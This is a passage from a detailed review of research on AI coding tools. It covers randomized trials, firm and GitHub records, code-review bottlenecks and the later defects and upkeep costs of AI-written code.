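Both new ranges include zero, so neither result by itself shows that AI saved time. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks that AI probably made these programmers faster by early 2026, and that the measured savings are too low because some programmers and tasks were missing from the data. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided submitting issues that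 would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 4%, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI saves about half the time across all ten tasks. If the programmer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 4%.

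Other problems affected the measurements. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some said the quality of their work, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI, so the times weren't always for the same work. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

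TFD (2026), an outside analyst, looked for signs of larger time savings within the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated a saving of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to gain the most. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favorable work in the sample, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. As TFD says, this is a rough illustration. Even its favorable assumptions may be too cautious, because finishing an issue in 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90%, far more than the 25% that TFD used as an upper end.

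METR is considering several new designs. It could assign each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would prevent programmers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part. It could also run short, intensive experiments at higher pay, or return to fixed tasks chosen by the researchers, as in the trials by Peng and Paradis, though those tasks would be less realistic than the programmers' own work.

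### Other recent experiments

The experiments published since METR's first trial are mostly small, and their results vary widely with the task. In *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026), programmers built two app screens from detailed designs, and AI cut the average time by 47% to 69%, depending on the programming framework. The screens built with AI also contained more of the required elements. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people with AI completed more of each part of a 25-minute exercise than 14 people without it, and more of their work was correct.

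The result was very different in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), which compared programmers at a company over two days. On the first day, those with an agent finished 3 of 12 assignments within the time limit, compared with 9 of 12 for those without it. On one task, both programmers with the agent ran out of time at 30 minutes, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. Finishing in time did not always mean the work was correct. One programmer with the agent finished a debugging task within the limit but, like everyone else who tried it, missed at least one of the program's six errors.

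*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) found that programmers were faster when they used either Copilot's chat or its code suggestions alone, but found no clear gain when they used both on the same task. One possible reason is the time they spent refining their prompts.

A screen design is close to a complete specification, because a programmer can compare it with the finished screen at a glance. Robot software has to work with particular equipment, and its faults are harder to see. This could explain why the screen-building and robotics results differ, but neither study tested that explanation, and both are too small to support a general rule.

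The results of larger field experiments also differ. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews those that randomly gave programmers AI in their normal work. It reports that some found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise.

The trials described here compare working with AI to working without it, so their results combine the time AI saves with the time checking takes. None of them randomly varied how carefully people checked. A more direct test would let everyone use AI and randomly decide which patches they had to read in full. Researchers could then measure the reading time and count the faults missed in each group of patches. Recruiting would also be easier, because nobody would have to give up AI.

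### Costs and benefits outside the timed task

Randomized trials have an advantage over company records and surveys because random assignment can show that AI caused a change in how long a given set of tasks took. The results apply to the tools and people of the time, and even METR's follow-up began with the tools of August 2025, well before today's agents.

A trial that times individual programmers can miss work that AI shifts to their colleagues. If AI saves an author 20 minutes but the reviewer needs 25 extra minutes to understand the patch, the team loses 5 minutes, while the trial records a 20-minute saving. Surveys can also omit this work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, employees estimated the hours they saved or lost by using their own AI tools, but not the time they spent on AI-generated material from colleagues.

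The trials also stop measuring time too early to record most latent defects. METR's trial followed most patches until the project merged them, and Peng's ended as soon as the tests passed. In both, if a fault appeared six months later, the time the programmer didn't spend preventing it would count as time saved. Two experiments, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), found that people who worked with AI understood the code less well, which could make later faults slower to fix.

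*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that assigned tasks also can't show whether people get more done in their actual jobs. Programmers use agents partly for work they would not otherwise have done. Employees in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* described using agents to explore, to work in unfamiliar code and to do tasks they would have put off. A trial that compares AI with working by hand will either leave such tasks out, as METR's follow-up largely did, or credit AI with saving hours that nobody would have spent. Somebody still has to check the result, and if the task would otherwise have been left undone, all the time spent checking is additional work, which is worthwhile only if the result justifies that time.

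## Records from firms and GitHub: more code, longer review

Most of the trials timed individual programmers and left out their reviewers. Firms' records cover both, because the same systems log when a programmer submits a pull request, when a reviewer responds and when somebody approves it. The records also span years of ordinary work. Their weakness is that firms and programmers chose when to start using AI tools instead of being assigned them at random, and early adopters tend to differ from the rest.

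Researchers therefore compare changes over time instead of levels. Suppose one firm starts using coding agents in March and then produces 30% more pull requests, while firms still without agents produce 10% more. The difference of 20 percentage points is the estimated effect of the agents. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if the two groups would have grown equally without agents. Researchers can check whether they grew equally before March. But if the firm also began a large new product in March, the estimate would still overstate the agents' effect.

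### Longer review at several hundred firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this method to several hundred firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineers are working on. The data combine GitHub records with calendars, personnel records and Jira, a task-tracking program. A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, so resolved issues measure finished work better than pull requests do.

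The paper's results changed between versions. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the figures from the November 14 version.

| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version, as Woodruff reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 36% more |
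| Resolved issues | No significant rise | 13.7% more, borderline significant |

*Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream about the study, gives the same number of firms and 720,542 developers for the newer version.

In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, and their November estimate is slightly above that limit. The November version adds five months of data, from a time when agents were improving quickly, and covers fewer firms. Either change could have raised the estimates. Older coding assistants had much smaller effects in both versions. The August estimates were increases of 12% in lines of code and 5% in pull requests, both of which could be due to chance. In November, the estimated effect on resolved issues was close to zero.

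Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its programmers ignore the tools, so the effect on people who use agents is probably larger than they measured. Output could also have risen while the number of issues stayed flat, if the issues became bigger. To check this, they trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer to resolve. The average predicted time did not change.

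In the November figures, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 59% longer. Reviewers also wrote 39% more comments per change. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) adds that reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests had not become larger. It is a weak source because it is an AI-generated summary of the August version, but if it is right, the drafts had become worse.

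Chen and Stratton also estimate that the labor firms put into coding fell by 23%, while the labor they put into review rose by 43%. The second figure is a direct estimate of the review work that most of the trials left out. Because the number of pull requests rose by 36%, review labor per pull request rose by only about 6%. If these estimates are comparable, most of the added time before approval was spent waiting rather than reading.

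The same figures give a rough idea of the backlog. The average number of pull requests awaiting approval equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the average number of days each one waits. If 36% more arrive and each waits 56% longer, about 2.1 times as many are open at any moment. Programmers then have more unfinished changes to keep in mind, and each change is more likely to conflict with one merged first.

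Firms can't easily shorten reviews by hiring more people. By Woodruff's account, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whose project had only one person authorized to approve changes, a senior engineer who could look at the junior's work about once a week. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

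### One firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so the results are closer to a best case than an average one.

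The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first, and to about 1.5 times its earlier level with accumulated use. The rest of the rise occurred at the same time among developers who used AI and those who didn't, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Better models, AI reviewers or pressure to meet the target may have raised everyone's output.

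Programmers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. The estimate for older projects was only 12% and could be due to chance, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed down programmers on large, mature projects.

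Review could not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human review shares to the growth in volume gives these approximate numbers:

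| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without writing a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold, and the number approved without a comment almost tripled. The records don't show whether reviewers who approved without commenting had read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or had barely looked at it.

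The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim more, because these measures miss unnoticed faults, failures in use and code that has become harder to change.

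Among pull requests that people reviewed, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. This suggests that reviewers had more to ask or took longer to get back to the change, rather than that authors had more to fix. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, however, a larger share of changes needed revision. The difference may come from the companies' rules, or from the label that marks pull requests as AI-written, which the company attached by a process the researchers could not observe.

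Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44 pull requests per developer per month, the April figure comes to roughly $19 per pull request, not counting anyone's time.

Review may also have become lighter for reasons unrelated to agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in comparison projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. Developers in the comparison projects may have used AI without leaving any visible trace, which weakens the comparison a little.

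Figures from companies that sell engineering software deserve less weight than these studies, even when they use similar data. Jellyfish advertises that companies in the top quarter of AI adoption produce twice as many pull requests as low adopters. This compares different companies, and those that adopt most may already have been more productive. He and colleagues found that early adopters inside their company had written far more pull requests than their coworkers before using any AI. Sellers also have reason to stress good news. Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper and commented that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. By August, the paper reported that more changes needed revision.

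### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code until developers published it. (Demirer also worked on the model of chained tasks.) For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools, and measured several stages of the work. A commit is a set of edits that a developer saves together with a short description. Commits go into pull requests, and projects periodically publish releases, which are numbered versions for people to use.

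They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately, and this was less likely a year before. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% more | 741% more |
| Files changed | 51% more | 187% more |
| Commits | 36% more | 109% more |
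| Pull requests | 11% more | 65% more |
| Projects worked on | 14% more | 26% more |
| Releases | 10% more | 20% more |

Adding the effects of three kinds of AI coding tool gives 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The first kind is autocomplete, meaning GitHub Copilot as it was in 2022. The second is interactive agents, such as Claude Code, which write code under a developer's supervision. The third works alone and submits its own pull requests.

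The 741% gain is an average of individual percentages, so someone who goes from 10 lines a week to 200 raises it more than someone who goes from 2,000 to 4,000. The total amount of code these developers wrote did not necessarily grow eightfold. The most active quarter of developers made 62% more commits with interactive agents, and the least active quarter made 217% more.

People may also adopt a tool because they are about to be busy. To estimate this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits months later. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but even if it caused none, busy periods would explain only a small part of the 109%.

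The figure for releases is the least certain. It includes only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample, so the first and last rows of the table partly describe different people. It also varies by tool. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code but hardly changed among adopters of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, since a project that publishes monthly will have twelve releases a year however much code its developers write.

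### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding on the design. If AI multiplies the code but human effort stays the same, that effort limits the result.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily code and human effort can replace each other. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At high values, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. A value of 0.25 best fit the autocomplete data. This means that if code becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, a developer who wants to keep costs down raises the ratio of code to effort by only about 0.25%.

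Let A be the factor by which the input from below grows, and w the weight of that input in the stage's output. With an elasticity of 0.25 and unchanged human effort, the stage's output grows by the factor

(w × A⁻³ + 1 − w)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. In a single stage where code and review have equal weights, w is 0.5. If the code doubles, A⁻³ is 1/8, the bracket is 0.5625, and output rises by 21%. If the code becomes unlimited, A⁻³ falls to zero, the bracket is 0.5, and output rises by 26%. Doubling the code therefore brings most of the gain possible from more code alone. If code and review both double, output doubles.

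The weight that fits the data is 0.75, not 0.5, so code matters more than in this example. With that weight, doubling the code raises the output of one stage by 43%, and unlimited code raises it by 59%. But code has to pass through five stages before it reaches a release, and each stage reduces the gain again. Starting from the measured increase in lines, the formula gives these predictions:

| Stage | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, measured | Interactive agents, predicted | Interactive agents, measured |
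|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 55% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model fits autocomplete well, partly because Demirer and colleagues chose its two numbers to do so. Its prediction for interactive agents is more informative. If agents only wrote lines, releases would rise by the same 9%, even though agents increased lines far more than autocomplete did. The measured increases are larger at every stage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with the later work, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks.

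The model assumes that people don't shift their effort between stages. In practice, a programmer who writes less by hand can review more, as Chen and Stratton's labor estimates suggest, which should preserve more of the gain. The model also groups checking with design and coordination, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from checking.

Another problem is that the low elasticity depends heavily on the first step, where a 228% increase in lines becomes a 51% increase in files. If AI uses more lines to do the same thing, the true increase in code was smaller, less of it was lost at that step, and the elasticity should be higher. Demirer and colleagues reply that programmers using autocomplete accept or reject every suggestion, and that the length of the code can't affect a count of pull requests or releases. They are right about the counts, but the autocomplete argument is weaker because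 a programmer may well accept eight suggested lines where they would have typed three. The decline from 36% more commits to 10% more releases is better evidence that later stages hold back the gains, because it doesn't depend on the length of the code.

### New apps that few people use

More software is also reaching the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in several app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. New Android apps had been declining for years, then recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000.

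Total use of the new programs did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months, and the total stayed flat or fell in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

These data can't show whether the additional apps are worse. Their makers may have skipped the testing and polishing that would have made them worth using. But even good apps could fail to find an audience when twice as many arrive, because users have limited time and a store's search page shows only a few results. The data also leave out software that firms build for their own use, which employers can tell people to use.

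### Code that never reaches a commit

Some AI-written code is removed before anyone else could review it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits. The researchers replayed every edit in sequence to check whether each line the agent wrote was still there when the developer committed the work.

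About 59% of the agent's lines survived. Developers dropped about 30% before committing, and the agent itself replaced most of the rest. In a sample of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form, so developers had mostly thrown the code away rather than moved or reworded it. In sessions with Claude Code, developers corrected or interrupted the agent, rejected its work, or reported a failure after about half of their requests.

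The first release of the data, in April 2026, put survival at only 44%, a figure Bhati (2026) still uses in *Beyond Code Generation*. The September release has more than three times as many sessions, and a smaller share of them come from Claude Code. Agents may have improved between the releases, but the rise in survival doesn't prove that, because the two releases also cover different users and tools.

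Survival is a poor measure of quality, because code also survives when nobody examines it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% where the developer wrote some of the code. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have done better work in the first group, or people may have checked it less. Their security results make the second explanation more plausible. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, 0.15 in those with mixed authorship and 0.12 in those written by people alone. However, the types of project may also differ between these groups, and a scanner finds only the patterns it is programmed to detect.

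The true survival rate is probably lower than 59%, because the recording tool saves nothing when a developer abandons a session without committing. The sample is also limited to early adopters on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool.

Some discarded code is useful. A developer may ask for a quick draft, learn from it that the approach is wrong and start again within ten minutes. But someone still has to look at the draft to reject it, and that work doesn't appear in the commit or the pull request. Review then adds more work for the author. Developers at Google spend about 60 minutes per change answering reviewers and making corrections, according to research that Bhati cites.

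### Why finished work grows more slowly than code

Woodruff reads Chen and Stratton's results as good news. In Woodruff's view, finished work rose by only 14% while pull requests rose by 36% because the firms' reviewers received more code of lower quality, caught the faults and sent the code back. Two other results support this explanation: comments and revisions increased, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams were approving AI-written code without reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures.

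Review probably did filter out many faults, but it can't account for the whole difference. Reviewers who ask for changes usually approve the corrected version, so most of that work is still merged, only later. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the period, compared with 91% before. Rejection on that scale would cancel only a small part of a 36% increase. Bug reports are also a slow and incomplete measure, because users report only the faults they run into.

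A longer review queue alone explains even less. Suppose a firm receives 100 pull requests in a five-day week and takes two days to approve each one, so about 40 are waiting at any time. After the changes that Chen and Stratton measured, it receives 136 a week, takes about three days to approve each one and has about 85 waiting. The extra 45 are about a third of a week's work. Once the queue stops growing, the firm finishes 136 pull requests a week, each only about a day later than before. Review would hold back finished work for months only if the queue kept growing or programmers abandoned their pull requests.

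That leaves the possibility that each pull request now accomplishes less. In the November figures, firms produced about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue. Some of the extra ones may be experiments, small improvements nobody had requested, or repairs to earlier AI-written code. Such work can be useful without resolving an issue. The *SWE-chat* and app store results fit this explanation, since they show people producing a good deal of code that goes unused.

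Demand may also set a limit. Programmers can't resolve more issues than the firm has thought of, and somebody must decide what customers want before an agent can build it. If demand is the limit, faster review would get features to customers sooner but wouldn't add many more.

The records don't show how much each explanation contributes, because none of these studies tallied the reasons pull requests failed to become finished work. A firm could find out by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams. If those teams then finished more work, review was limiting their output, but if only their waiting time fell, something else was.

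The evidence that review itself became more expensive is stronger, since firms put 43% more labor into it and still took longer to approve each change. Some of the increase was deliberate. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-written code after such code had caused outages.

The pressure to reduce review time is likely to grow. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. The projection assumes that review is the main limit on output, so the larger number is doubtful. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to this pressure. They can make changes smaller and easier to understand, or let more changes through without a person reading them, and the average approval time will fall either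 way. The company with the doubling target had begun to approve some pull requests automatically by spring 2026.

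## Defects and upkeep costs that appear later

Bug reports did not rise significantly at firms that adopted coding agents, but users can take months to run into a fault. Some faults, like the leap-year fault in the calendar library, appear only with a rare input, though a careful reviewer could find them in the patch. Other faults depend on code or requests that don't exist yet when the reviewer approves the patch.

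Suppose the maintainer decides that one month after 31 January is 28 February, and the library does that. Six months later, another programmer writes a billing program that calculates each payment date by adding one month to the previous one. A customer who signed up on 31 January pays on 28 February and then on the 28th of every month after that, although the contract says the last day of the month. Each piece of code does what its author intended. The library's reviewer could not have checked the two together, because nobody had written the billing program yet.

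Duplicated code is easy to miss because a reviewer normally sees only the changed lines and a little of the code around them. If an agent writes a function that does the same job as one elsewhere in the codebase, the new function may be correct, and the reviewer will notice the duplication only by remembering the original or searching for it. As with the pasted table of month lengths, the harm comes later, when someone corrects only one copy.

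Whether a design choice is a mistake can depend on what people ask for later. It is sensible for every function in a library to assume the Gregorian calendar until someone needs another calendar, and then every function has to be rewritten. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt, because they save work now but make later changes harder or even impossible. The reviewer has to guess which changes are coming. Preparing for too many is also a mistake, since code that can handle ten calendars is harder to read and may only ever need one.

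### How researchers measure upkeep

Researchers can't observe future costs at the time of a merge, so they count things that tend to go with them.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it stands in for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Later changes that undo the patch | Changes the project regrets | People correct most faults without undoing the patch |
| Churn | Lines that somebody later changes or deletes | Unstable code | People also change good code to add features |
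| Bug fixes | Later changes that correct a fault | Faults that got past review | Somebody has to judge the purpose of every change |
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a program finds in the code | Work needed to look into possible faults | Many warnings are false alarms |
| Complexity | Branches, loops and nesting | Difficulty of understanding the code | The total grows with the size of the project |
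| Duplication | Repeated passages | Places that people must change together | Most tools miss a copy in different words |
| Time for the next developer | Minutes needed to extend the code | Maintainability itself | Trials can afford only small tasks |

The last measure is the closest to what maintainability means, but it requires recruiting programmers and giving them work. The others come from project histories, so researchers can apply them to millions of lines of code.

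### Giving the code to another programmer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured the next developer's time directly in a two-part experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional programmers. In late 2024, one group added a search by time to a recipe-finding web application. They produced 39 versions with AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 without. Then 75 other programmers each received one version at random and added a search by cost, without using AI.

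The median time for the second task was 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the trial can't rule out that such code takes about a fifth longer to extend. Borg and colleagues had hoped for many more participants. With 75, they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

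The researchers also scored the finished code with CodeHealth, a measure from 1 to 10 that deducts points for patterns known to make code harder to work with. The averages were almost the same, at 8.49 for code that began with AI and 8.44 for the rest. (Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth.) Programmers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the others. Typically, they added a check for cost to a function that already checked the search text and the time. But they also simplified such functions more often and were less likely to pass around long lists of separate values.

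Random assignment applied only to the second group. In the first group, people used AI if they had said they preferred working with it, so any difference in the code could come from the people rather than the tools. Only a third of the programmers assigned to the second task handed in a working solution. If bad code made some of the others give up, the completion times don't reflect their difficulties.

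### Projects before and after Cursor

The results are less favorable for whole projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used settings files saved with project code to identify 806 GitHub projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It then compared how these projects and 1,380 similar projects without such files changed from month to month until August 2025.

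In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. The gain was gone after two months. The effects on quality lasted:

- Static-analysis warnings rose by 30%.
- Complexity rose by 42%.
- Duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

Most of this increase reflects larger projects rather than worse code. When He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code in each project, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The remaining 9% suggests that code written with Cursor was slightly harder to understand than other code. Larger projects still take more work to maintain, because they have more warnings to look into and more code to understand.

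He and colleagues also found that projects add less code after their warnings and complexity rise, and they describe a cycle in which early speed creates debt that later slows the project down. But their numbers show that debt can explain only part of the slowdown. By their estimate, complexity would have to rise by roughly 300%, or warnings by roughly 500%, to cancel the speed gain from Cursor. They measured increases of 42% in complexity and 30% in warnings. They think many developers probably tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. The speed gain continued in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

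The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so these results show the effect of adding Cursor to common practice in 2024 and 2025, not the effect of AI as a whole. A survey by Google's DORA research program found a similar combination. According to Bhati's summary, the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals associated greater use of AI with faster but less stable software delivery, though the instability may have had other causes.

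### Copies that differ in wording

The small rise in duplicated lines may be misleading, because the tool He and colleagues used usually looks for at least ten identical statements in a row or 100 identical symbols and words. An AI system that needs a function is more likely to write it from scratch than to copy and paste it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such rewritten copies in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. A language model turned every function into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to functions with similar purposes. The researchers then scored each pull request by the closest match between any new function and any function already in the project, with 1 meaning identical.

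The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Ordinary measures of length and complexity hardly differed between the two groups. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often rebuild what a project already has. The evidence is suggestive but comes from only one project. The measure also gives a pull request with many new functions more chances of a close match, so if agents simply add more functions, they will score higher even when each function is as original as a person's.

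Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion-detection program on review comments from many Python projects. Reviewers expressed slightly less anger and disgust about agents' pull requests than about people's. The researchers take this as a sign that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful. They may be right, but the tone of a comment doesn't show what the reviewer missed, and reviewers may see no point in being angry with an agent.

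### Following merged code for a year

Several studies from 2026 follow individual changes after they are merged. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. It recorded when a later commit changed or deleted each line, and classified that commit by its purpose.

Overall, agents' lines were about as likely to be short-lived as people's. At any given time after the merge, an agent's line was 1.11 times as likely to be changed, with a plausible range from 0.85 to 1.45. But corrections, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, were 49% more frequent for agents' lines, with a plausible range from 5% to 112%. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Reverts were too rare to show whether agents' lines were reverted more often.

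Automatic scanners also flagged more possible security faults in agents' code when it was merged. The most serious kind of warning was 51% more frequent per line. Scanners need no follow-up period, so a project could run them before approving the code.

Xia and Miller then looked at why agents' code fared much worse in some projects than in others. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, agents' lines were changed sooner relative to people's. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with a relative rate of change about 6% higher. This fits the idea that review prevents later work, but it is weak evidence. The rate includes changes made for any reason, such as adding new features, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

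Xia and Miller also found that when agents had written a larger share of a project's code, a larger share of the next month's commits were corrections, including those made by people. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was a correction were about 8% higher. The statistical model accounts for each project's usual level and its number of commits, but Xia and Miller describe no adjustment for other trends over the year.

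*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted fixes to whole pull requests instead of lines. For each merged pull request, it searched the next 30 days for a fix that touched one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the fix corrected the earlier change, and a human check of 60 cases it classified as corrections found 54 to be right. Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39.

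Half of these fixes came within the first week. When an agent had written the code, that same agent submitted about 70% of the fixes. Some may therefore have completed unfinished work instead of repairing hidden faults. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) also found signs of this when they inspected 20 cases in which the agent Devin later changed its own code, 14 of which belonged to the original piece of work.

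### How much depends on the method

Rahman and colleagues investigated why studies of this kind disagree. They analyzed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, using 88 methods, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly every analysis, though the difference was often not statistically significant. For Devin, which works more independently, whether the code outlasted human code depended on the method.

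One reason is that a few pull requests can dominate a count of lines. A single pull request contained 42% of all of Devin's lines, and hardly any of them changed later. Devin's code therefore looked durable when every line had equal weight, but short-lived when every pull request did.

Lines of code from the same project are not independent, because one commit can change hundreds of them. Treating them as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when they treated lines as independent. Only 3 did when they accounted for the grouping of lines by project, about as many as chance would produce. Within projects, the analyses could detect only differences of roughly threefold or more, in either direction, so finding none doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human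 code.

The finding that agents' code needs more corrections depends on how researchers identify corrections. Simple rules look for words such as "fix" in the commit's description, so they would count a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", which only changed formatting. Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data using both simple rules and labels from language models. Agents' lines received 32% fewer corrections than people's with the rules and 37% more with the language models' labels. Neither difference was statistically significant.

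The language models' labels deserve more weight than the simple rules' labels, because the models agreed with human judgments about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the rules did much worse. The models' labels are also consistent with Xia and Miller's result. But when Rahman and colleagues counted commits instead of lines, about one in four later changes fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

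Together, the studies make it likely that agents' code merged in 2025 needed somewhat more repair than human code, though the baseline rate of repair was low. The difference could be close to zero, since the two plausible ranges start at 5% more corrections and 10% higher odds of a fix. Some of the code counted as human also surely came from an AI assistant without being marked, which makes the comparison less reliable.

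### Why the trial and the project histories disagree

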